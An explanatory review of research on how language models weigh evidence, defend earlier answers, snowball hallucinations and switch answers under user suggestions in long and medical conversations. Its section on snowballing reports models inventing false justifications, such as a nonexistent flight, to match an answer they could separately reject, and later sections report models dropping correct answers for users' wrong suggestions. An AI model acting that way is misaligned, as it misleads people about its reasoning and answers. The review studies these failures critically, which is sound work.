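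McCoy told the newspaper that the newer reasoning models were especially bad at this. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the published paper as finding that such models "underused the 0 response", the option for no change. This seems at odds with the logic conversations of Sadhu and colleagues, where reasoning mode nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and contrary facts, and where most models rarely changed an answer after an irrelevant fact. The results are compatible if extended reasoning helps a model work out what a relevant fact implies but also lets it find significance in an irrelevant one. A model can also read a great deal into a fact without changing its yes/no answer.

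The script concordance test measures how a model reads evidence, and experts judged its red herrings uninformative. But the case supplies the proposed diagnosis, so the model hasn't committed to an answer, and nobody varied the diagnosis while keeping the finding the same. The 90 per cent figure also combines "more likely" and "less likely" answers, so it would be the same whether a model took every red herring as support for the proposed diagnosis or as evidence against it.

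### Confidence after irrelevant and mixed evidence

The direction of over-reading is easier to see in an experiment that measured confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and school arithmetic, first with no evidence and then with several kinds. Their irrelevant evidence was the supporting text for a different question. Their mixed evidence consisted of the right supporting text plus negated versions of about half its sentences. The models stated how confident they were in their answers, and these are the averages:

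| Model and questions | No evidence | Irrelevant | Mixed | Genuine support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.851 | 0.714 | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.925 | 0.922 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 0.924 | 0.890 | 0.957 | 0.991 |

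Irrelevant evidence lowered the models' confidence in five of the six rows, when it should have left confidence unchanged. If the models had read this evidence as confirming their answers, their confidence would have risen. Some of the fall was reasonable, because the irrelevant text also made the models less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions dropped from 67 to 53 per cent.

Mixed evidence raised confidence in every row, and for GPT-3.5 on science and trivia it raised confidence as much as genuine support did. But about two-thirds of the sentences in the mixed text were true and pointed to the right answer, so the text was informative. The models used it well. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions, for example, rose from 73 to 90.5 per cent. Their rise in confidence therefore only superficially resembles that of the students who read two opposing studies of capital punishment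 and became more confident in their own view.

The models in this experiment also didn't commit to an answer before reading the evidence. Each average is their confidence in the answer they gave afterward, which may have differed between conditions. Answering first could matter a lot. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude quiz, whether GPT-4o was underconfident or overconfident after blank advice depended on whether it could see its earlier answer.

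### Telling a model that it has already decided

The 2024 survey of 30 biases by Malberg and colleagues includes an early attempt to vary the commitment itself. In its test of confirmation bias, the model plays a manager who has made a proposal, and it reads arguments against that proposal. The manager is still undecided in one version of the prompt and has already decided in the other. The model then reports how many of the arguments are relevant. The score is positive, up to 1, if the model counts fewer arguments as relevant when told it has already decided.

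GPT-4o's average score was 0.00 over about 1,000 such tests. This is some evidence that merely stating that a decision had been made did not lead it to dismiss objections. But all the arguments opposed the proposal, so the test is about whether a model gives contrary evidence too little weight. A model could pass it and still read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. The score also depends only on how many arguments the model calls relevant, so a model that calls every argument relevant in both versions scores zero, even if it would then give them little weight.

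The same survey includes two other relevant tests. In the test for *conservatism* (revising beliefs too slowly), the model reads three reasons why option A is better than B, a statement that A is clearly better, and then three reasons why B is better. The researchers also swap the two options, so a model with no bias towards the earlier conclusion should show no consistent preference for the option introduced first. GPT-4o scored 0.33, a moderate preference for that option. The evidence is mixed and the stated conclusion varies, but the reasons supporting that conclusion always come first, so the order of the reasons alone could explain the preference. The test also records only the model's final preference, not how it read the three later reasons.

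In a test of *escalation of commitment*, the prompt attributes a past decision to the model or to someone else, supplies evidence that the decision was wrong, and asks how likely the model is to change it. GPT-4o scored 0.12, meaning it was slightly less likely to change decisions described as its own. Wang and Koch later found a far larger effect of attribution in the same model, but they gave it a moral position and no evidence. All of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o's behavior is weak evidence of how current models behave.

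### Political motives, with and without a persona

People also misread evidence because they want a particular conclusion, such as the one their party favours. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*. Two studies published in 2026 tested language models for it and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American studies of political opinion on ten models, without assigning the models personas (*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*). In one of the original studies, participants read about a 2007 energy law. The opinions of those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later moved closer to their party's position. In another, participants read arguments for and against oil drilling or a bill on young immigrants. They rated the arguments in line with their party's stance only if they had been told that the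 parties were far apart on the issue.

The models did not reproduce these patterns. Across the conditions of each study, their opinions never correlated strongly with those of the human participants. In the two studies with ratings of argument strength, the models matched the direction of the human ratings in at most half of the conditions. These ratings show how a model reads mixed evidence, separately from its final opinion.

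These results don't show that the models read the arguments fairly, because Pate and colleagues measured resemblance to people, and a model could be biased in ways that people aren't. Several models also gave too few answers for a comparison, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was missing from all four comparisons of opinion. Most importantly, a prompt that mentions party loyalty would probably have little effect on a model that has no party, and the models hadn't given an earlier answer.

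In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) instructed eight models to answer as one of eight personas, defined by political or demographic attributes. The personas made the models up to 9 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90 per cent more likely to evaluate numerical evidence on gun control correctly when the right conclusion fit that persona's politics. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly didn't work.

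Much of the disagreement probably comes from the personas. Telling a model to speak as a committed partisan gives it a reason to write what such a person would write, including the mistakes. The context view would predict this, and the result is hard to interpret as a bias because the model may just be playing the part well. But personas may not explain everything, since Pate and colleagues reran one of their four studies on some models with demographic descriptions added and still found no human-like pattern. The tasks also differed, with Dash and colleagues using headlines and data that had a correct interpretation and Pate and colleagues asking for opinions on policy.

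A persona is a commitment only in a loose sense, since it just indicates who is speaking. The evidence on gun control also had a right answer, so a model that got it wrong misread informative evidence. These two studies are therefore suggestive at best about whether a model's own earlier answer affects how it reads an inconclusive report.

### A hidden fault in a simulated organism

The experiment in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining a commitment with uninformative evidence. It used simulated organisms, each with 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three measurable traits. Every organism had one hidden fault: a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that was always on. The genes, signals and traits had invented names, such as G012 for a gene, so models couldn't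 rely on knowledge of biology.

The models worked as agents, choosing and running experiments themselves. An agent could block, weaken or boost a gene, or switch on a signal, and then see how the three traits responded. It could run up to 31 experiments. Before attempting a repair, it had to name the fault, and it couldn't change that diagnosis afterwards.

Repair was much easier than diagnosis. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored the healthy traits every time, but Opus scored only 55 per cent on diagnosis and Sonnet 35 per cent. An agent can often compensate for a fault by adjusting a gene further down the chain, without correcting the fault itself.

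Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and every possible experiment, so they knew which results would distinguish the true fault from the alternatives. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. In 43 organisms, at least one other fault fitted the initial readings, but an experiment could rule it out. The agents ran such an experiment before their diagnosis in 91 per cent of sessions on these organisms, but they named the right fault in only 30 per cent of the sessions where they ran one.

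Distinguishing results were rarely hard to find. In 97 per cent of these sessions, at least one came from an experiment that changed a single gene or signal, and the agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing one. Sessions with more experiments than usual for a given model did not have a higher diagnosis rate (0.26, compared with 0.29 for the rest). The agents did little to seek out distinguishing results. 24.1 per cent of their experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2 per cent if they had chosen at random.

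### Whether the agents were defending a theory

An agent that collects the right evidence but names the wrong cause appears to have settled on a theory early and interpreted everything to fit it. One session seems to match this description closely. The agent suspected gene G008 and tested it three times in a row. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, but fourteen experiments later the agent still named G008 as the cause.

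But none of the agent's single-change experiments before the diagnosis separated the two explanations by the researchers' standard, which required the two predictions to differ by more than 0.10 on some trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the agent passed over several weak hints, which is a lesser failure than ignoring a refutation. It later got a clear refutation, a reading of 0.60 where its diagnosis implied 0.79, but by then the diagnosis was locked.

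Other figures also count against early theories as a general explanation. Diagnosis was no better on the organisms where only the true fault fitted the initial readings (0.31), even though no rival was equally plausible at that stage. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene in turn, using the formula behind the simulation but not the connections between the genes, scored only 10 per cent on diagnosis. The program formed no early theory, so the task is hard for more ordinary reasons.

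I would put more weight on a later part of the study than on the G008 session, because it comes closest to deleting a commitment from the transcript. The researchers took one session for each of the 43 organisms, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and reduced it to a plain list of experiments and results. Opus 4.6 had run 42 of these sessions. When it read the lists without its earlier remarks, it named the correct fault 58 per cent of the time, which matched its rate in the live sessions on those organisms. If its earlier guesses had been holding it back, removing them should have helped. The result isn't conclusive, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and limiting Opus to a single short reply may have hurt it as much as removing its guesses helped.

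### Decisive results and empty ones

To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models single results. Each question gave two possible faults, the reading each one predicted, and the reading observed. The prompt included a warning that readings often miss a correct prediction by up to 0.05. The models could answer A, B or "undetermined". If fault A predicts 0.40, fault B predicts 0.62 and the observed reading is 0.41, the result supports A. If B predicts 0.42 instead, the answer is "undetermined", because both predictions are within 0.05 of the reading.

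On 69 results where the predictions were at least 0.14 apart, all seven models were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time. On 43 results where the predictions differed by no more than 0.03, they gave the correct answer, "undetermined", only 30 to 53 per cent of the time. Random choice among three answers would score 33 per cent. The models usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer.

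These 43 results do carry some information. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the predictions are 0.03 apart and the reading matches A's prediction exactly, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 in favour of A, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.62. If the predictions are 0.01 apart, the ratio is about 1.06. A model that picks the closer prediction is therefore choosing the one the evidence favours, but it is wrong to treat such slight evidence as support worth reporting.

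In a second set of questions, the researchers added one line assigning the model a working hypothesis, A or B, and asked whether to retain it, revise it, or call the result uninformative. When the results were decisive, the models gave up a contradicted hypothesis 94 to 100 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a strong attachment to the assigned hypothesis. DeepSeek V3 erred in the other direction, keeping a supported hypothesis only 74 per cent of the time.

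The table shows what happened with the 43 uninformative results. The "retain" column is the remainder after subtracting the other two answers.

| Model | "Undetermined", no hypothesis | "Uninformative", with hypothesis | "Revise" | "Retain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 35% | 63% | 5 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 51% | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 63% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 40% | 13 | 13 |
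| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 35% | 8 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37% | 58% | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 33% | 60% | 5 | 12 |

Each model wrongly abandoned its hypothesis in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. In those cases, it read too much into the evidence but took it as counting against the hypothesis rather than confirming it.

The "retain" answers are harder to interpret. The seven models gave 91 of them, compared with 51 "revise" answers. If the models had only been picking the closer prediction, and the assigned hypothesis was the closer one half the time, the two totals should have been about equal. The surplus could be confirmatory reading. But the question combines how a model reads the result with what it should do next, so a model that found the result uninformative could also sensibly have answered "retain", since such a result gives no reason to change the hypothesis.

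GPT-5.1 is the most suggestive case, since it recognised fewer uninformative results when given a hypothesis and answered "retain" 20 times and "revise" 8 times. The other six models recognised more of them, perhaps because the new wording listed "uninformative" as an option. Individual figures for these items shifted by up to 0.14 when the researchers repeated the test, so a fall of 0.18 in GPT-5.1 alone is weak evidence. The hypothesis also came from the prompt, not from an earlier answer by the model.

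### When the model has to work out the predictions

In the last set of questions, the models read the full list of experiments from a session. When the researchers told them what result each of two faults would produce in every experiment, accuracy was 88 to 100 per cent, so the models could find a decisive result in a long record. When the researchers named the two faults but left out the expected results, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out what each explanation implies.

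The explanation fits the other models well, but not Qwen 3.5. That model scored 53 per cent when choosing between two named faults and 77 per cent when naming the fault with no candidates, which ought to be harder. The explanation also accounts for the gap between agents that pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down, which were right 71 per cent of the time, and those that pushed it in only one direction, which were right 4 per cent of the time. Opposite changes may make the implications easier to see, although an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

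This difficulty makes ambiguous evidence more common than it looks. A result may be decisive for anyone who can calculate what both explanations predict, but ambiguous for a model that can't. Without the predictions, the models answered "undetermined" in only one of 301 replies. An earlier answer could easily influence the choice in such cases, but Gogleva and colleagues assigned no working hypothesis in this part of the study, so their results don't show in which direction.

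## When models defend their earlier errors

A model may have to answer before it has worked out what its evidence implies, and then explain that answer. Several studies have found that models in this position give false explanations, and that errors already in the input make further errors more likely. In most of these studies, the model gets no new evidence after its first error, so it invents support for its answer rather than misreading new evidence.

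### A yes or no before the working

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) 1,500 yes/no questions. A third asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another third asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and none had. The rest listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether any series of flights led from one city to another, and none did.

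ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time. Theoretical results suggest that the computation a language model does for one token isn't enough to solve large prime-number or route problems, so the first word is partly a guess. ChatGPT got 60 per cent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 per cent wrong, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

One question asked GPT-4 whether a traveller could get from city F to city I. GPT-4 said yes and gave the route F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, B to I. Four of these five flights were in the list, but K to G was not. The researchers then opened a new conversation, supplied the same list and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. GPT-4 correctly replied that it wasn't.

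Zhang and colleagues checked the other false justifications in the same way. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The researchers call this pattern *hallucination snowballing* (a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported). They suggest that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first word, since the models were apparently able to reject them.

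The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. Every number in the prime-number test was prime, so "no" was the right answer whenever the researchers asked whether a proposed factor divided it. GPT-4 rejected its false factors 92 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence that it recognised its errors when we don't know how often it would also reject true factors. Braun found that models lean towards "no" when answering yes/no questions in English. ChatGPT did not always answer "no", though, since it recognised only 37 per cent of its errors on primes.

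Checking a single flight is also much easier than finding a route, so the second conversation changed the task as well as removing the "yes". Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rates to 9 per cent for ChatGPT and 4 per cent for GPT-4. The early answer may have caused the errors, but the result fits equally well with the models needing to write out intermediate steps to solve the problem. Snowballing also happened without an early "yes". Of the 58 errors GPT-4 still made, 55 included a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

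The flight questions are the closest to confirmatory reading, because GPT-4 was given the evidence, a list of flights, and misreported it in a way that supported its own answer. But the list wasn't ambiguous, and GPT-4 received it before answering. In the questions about primes and senators, the models were given no evidence.

### Chains of false claims in longer answers

Most questions don't force an early yes or no. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary long answers, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and reasoning mode off. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into separate factual claims and labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated a *relative risk* from pairs of neighbouring claims:

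relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

If false claims were scattered at random, the relative risk would be 1. It was 1.28 for the smallest model and rose with size to 2.85 for the largest.

Much of this has a dull explanation. A model that knows almost nothing about a topic will get most of its claims wrong, and those claims will sit next to each other whether or not one leads to another. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti repeated the calculation on *mixed* responses, which contained at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The relative risk was lower but still rose with size:

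| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk, mixed responses | Relative risk, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.85 |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball mistakes faster. However, the larger models made fewer unsupported claims in both columns, and their relative risk is higher mainly because its denominator is smaller. The smallest model's relative risk in mixed responses couldn't have exceeded 1.35, because the denominator was 0.74 and the numerator can't exceed 1. The difference between the two columns is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for each of the others. The odds ratio is about 1.4 for the smallest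 model and between 2.3 and 2.5 for the rest. By both measures, the effect grows clearly from the smallest model to the next and very little after that.

Looking only at mixed responses also doesn't fully remove the effect of topic, because a response with only one false claim and a response with only one true claim both count as mixed. Suppose that 15 per cent of claims are unsupported in half of the mixed responses and 60 per cent in the other half, and that no claim affects the next. An unsupported claim will usually come from the worse half, so the next claim will be unsupported 51 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent after a supported claim. That is a relative risk of about 1.7. These figures almost exactly match those for the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the example assumes no snowballing.

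Chakrabarti also tried to show that one false claim causes the next. Between two consecutive false claims, Chakrabarti steered the model away from words where it disagreed with a larger model unusually strongly or unusually weakly. This removed 21 to 60 per cent of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti had selected cases where the second claim was false, so generating the text again would have removed some of them anyway. For the 8-billion-parameter model, steering removed 33 to 39 per cent, while the table suggests that generating the text again would produce a supported claim about half the time.

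A version of the adjustment that covered the rest of each response lowered the rate of unsupported claims in all six models tested, while the opposite adjustment gave little or no benefit in four of them. This result is harder to dismiss, and it is decent evidence that erratic word choice contributes to false claims. It doesn't show that the models were defending their earlier errors, because the first false claim stayed in the text throughout.

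Replacing a model's earlier output tests more directly whether errors cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-total task, and the planted mistakes made later additions less accurate. They also looked at agents' failed attempts at three more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in 20 per cent of the failures in web research, 48 per cent in household tasks in a text-based simulation, and 33 per cent in online shopping. These are rough estimates, since it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong.

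### The same error in the user's message

If a model corrects a mistake in someone else's work but leaves the identical mistake in its own, it must already know enough to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models do this by planting errors in either the model's turn or the user's turn. The simplest gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. A second set consisted of faulty solutions to school maths problems, and a third contained real mistakes that models had made on harder problems.

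For each model, Tsui calculated a *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A score of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both cases, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Across 14 open models without reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. On the trivial questions, these models ended with the right answer 91 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 50 per cent when it was in their own. On the school maths problems, the figures were 88 and 18 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 41 per cent.

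The comparison changes more than the apparent author. The model had to write a new reply when the error was in the user's turn, but only had to continue the text when the error was in its own. After "The answer is 3", the most natural continuation is often to stop, and nobody had asked the model to check. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the author of an error from its position in the conversation. When Kumaran and colleagues planted a wrong answer and then asked the question again in a new prompt, Gemma 3 12B usually abandoned that answer.

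Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, which suggests that the models were continuing the text in the most familiar way rather than being strongly attached to the wrong answer. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in instruction-tuning datasets and found that the typical example in most of them contained none. In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. The polished answers used to train other models rarely include someone stopping to correct themselves halfway through.

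The label on the turn also seems to matter. Tsui compared two models' internal states at the last token of the error, much as Armstrong did for "yes" and "no", and averaged the difference between states when the error was in the model's turn and when it was in the user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's state towards the user's turn at that token raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 2 to 26 per cent, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65 per cent when the error was in the user's turn, so the shift recovered part of the difference. The word "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

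### When the model doesn't know better

A planted error may be one that the model would never make and could easily fix. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors in the user's turn, the models reached the right answer only 4 to 11 per cent of the time. So small models, at least, fail to correct most such errors even when the errors appear to come from someone else. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix them, or had it and failed to use it.

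This is very different from the 67 and 87 per cent that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the two tests involved different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one specific claim was true. Tsui showed the models a whole faulty answer, didn't say where the mistake was, and counted only a correct final answer as a success. GPT-4 once justified its claim that 9791 isn't prime by saying that it equals 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. When asked separately, it said that 9791 isn't divisible by 13. But showing that 9791 is prime requires ruling out every other possible factor too, so a model can reject its own justification without being able to correct its answer.

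A long record of uncorrected errors is poor evidence of bias. Before concluding that a model is defending an error, a tester needs to know that the same model can answer correctly when the error isn't in its context, and preferably that it can correct the error when someone else appears to have made it.

### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Reasoning models do much better on some of these tests. Their blind spots in Tsui's study were small, and some were negative, meaning the models recovered more often from errors in their own turn. Past errors also didn't affect them in the running-total task, perhaps because the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, as Sinha and colleagues noticed.

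A wrong answer can still do harm when a reasoning model has to engage with it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two incorrect draft solutions. They instructed the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the effect of one wrong draft on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

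| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% |

The strongest models lost little or nothing. This may be partly because the problems were easier for them, since the researchers picked problems that weaker open models sometimes got wrong.

The drafts came from three of the open models, so most of the models saw another model's work. That counts against the idea that models err here because they are defending their own answers. In a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it. This effect remained when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Some models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, did badly even when they had correctly judged the draft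 to be wrong. A model that rejects a draft and then repeats part of its method is clearly influenced by the draft but isn't defending its answer.

Some of the loss may come from the model having more to read. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context makes reasoning models less likely to start extra checks of their work, and that the checks they do make are less effective. But added length can't fully explain the effect of wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance, and length alone wouldn't make new solutions resemble the draft.

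The influence of earlier answers can build up when a model revises its own work. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems repeatedly, each time with its previous attempt in the prompt, and its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy instead. The model received no new evidence between attempts, so a user who saw it repeat an answer across revisions would have no more reason to believe that answer.

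Errors in a model's written reasoning often don't lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error partway through a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 per cent of cases, corrected the error in 27 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. A simpler scoring rule had put the last figure at 43 per cent, so the exact split is uncertain. Because a model can leave a false statement in its text without relying on it, an uncorrected error in a transcript doesn't show that the model persisted in it.

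## Anchoring over long conversations and medical consultations

In a real conversation, unlike in most tests of whether models defend their errors, information keeps arriving after the model's first answer. The model could become less likely to change that answer as its later replies build on it, or more likely as the user raises alternatives. Researchers have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether a new message contains a fact the model must reason about or an answer it can simply adopt.

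### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one task, the user asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An answer given before the message about melting will probably be three hours, but the correct answer is five.

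Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the model got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it got the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered scores by only about 5 per cent, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made the models much less reliable.

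The models mostly kept the ability to do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Good runs were only 16 per cent worse than with a single message, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This fits the idea that an early guess sets the course of a conversation. Of the four likely causes they list, only the models' heavy reliance on their earlier wrong attempts clearly involves the influence of a previous answer. The other three are that the models answer too soon, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write long replies full of assumptions.

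One variation gives a rough estimate of how much the transcript itself lowers scores. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it saw the same pieces with no conversation before them. Restating everything closed about half of the gap. The earlier turns were still lowering the score, although the cause could have been the length of the transcript as well as the answers in it.

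Newer models have improved a little. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by an average of 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

If reliance on early answers causes much of the drop, removing those answers should undo much of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations of the kind Laban and colleagues designed, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

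Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069, and by nearly the same amount when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies. A shorter transcript therefore doesn't explain the gain. The replies did some harm on average, but less than expected if early answers were the main reason models get lost. The average may combine larger effects in both directions, since a reply can contain useful work as well as a bad guess.

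Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. On its own, this isn't strong evidence that a single bad reply often ruins a conversation, because each conversation got about six attempts. If every attempt had a 15 per cent chance of a better result for any reason, six attempts would produce at least one improvement 62 per cent of the time. The researchers compared edited with unedited replays for one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that editing helped more than simply trying again. For the other four models, it's hard to tell how much of the 63.7 per cent is luck.

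### Sticking or switching

In Laban and colleagues' study, users only supply missing details, but people also suggest answers of their own, especially about their health. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested 17 models on this with a method they call *stick-or-switch*, which presents the options of a multiple-choice medical question over several messages. The model first chooses between two options. If it chooses the target answer, the next message offers another option and asks whether to stick with that answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the options run out.

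The method tests three abilities separately. In the first test, the model has to defend the correct answer against wrong suggestions. In the second, the researchers remove the correct answer, so the model has to defend "none of the above", which they treat as an abstention. In the third, the model has already abstained, and it should switch to the next suggestion only if that suggestion is correct.

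The table gives results for the hardest questions, which come from clinical cases published in the *JAMA* family of medical journals. In the "kept" columns, a question counts as a success only if the model chose the target at the start and never changed its answer.

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct answer kept | Abstention kept | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the correct suggestion |
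|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 52.5% | 38.9% | 19.8% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

Most models did worse when the options came one at a time, the opposite of what we would expect if an early answer became harder to change with each turn. Guo and colleagues call this drop the *conversation tax*. For GPT-5.2 it was small, at most 2.5 percentage points on each of the three question sets.

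The drop in accuracy over a conversation doesn't have to come from social pressure. A model that switches away from the right answer never gets a chance to switch back, so even random errors add up. A model that keeps the right answer 90 per cent of the time at each of three choices will finish with it only 73 per cent of the time.

Models, even GPT-5.2, gave up abstentions more readily than correct answers. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper gives every model the same single-message baseline for abstention as for accuracy, which is probably a mistake. The final rates don't depend on those baselines. Giving up an abstention also differs somewhat from giving up an answer. A model that rejects lupus and says "none of the above" hasn't yet said anything about sarcoidosis, so it has to make a new judgment when the user suggests it.

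Guo and colleagues also describe *blind switching*, in which a model that has abstained adopts correct and wrong suggestions equally often. The three larger Qwen 3 models fit this description very well. They kept the correct answer about 6 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 13 per cent on the other two, almost exactly the chances of winning four and three coin tosses in a row, so they may not have been weighing the suggestions at all. Most of the other models also switched too readily, but they favoured correct suggestions, often by 30 points or more.

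### Confidence over five turns

A model might also become more confident in an answer each time it rereads its own replies, even if the answer doesn't visibly change. Harshavardhan (2026) looked for this effect in three models in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*. The study followed each first answer with four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail, and kept the whole conversation in the input.

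Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average between the first and fifth turns. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither rise was statistically significant. When Claude answered the same questions in separate conversations, its confidence hardly changed, so the fall seems to be linked to the conversation.

This is thin evidence. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in these conversations, and almost all of Claude's fall in confidence came from the five open-ended ones. On factual questions the models started out almost certain, so their confidence had no room to rise. One of the follow-up requests asked what the model was most and least confident about, which may itself encourage hedging. The paper also describes this request as the source of the confidence figures. It appeared only once per conversation,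 so it isn't clear how one conversation produced two readings. The study doesn't support the idea that models in general grow steadily more confident as they talk, but it is too small to rule it out.

### Cancer cases in three rounds

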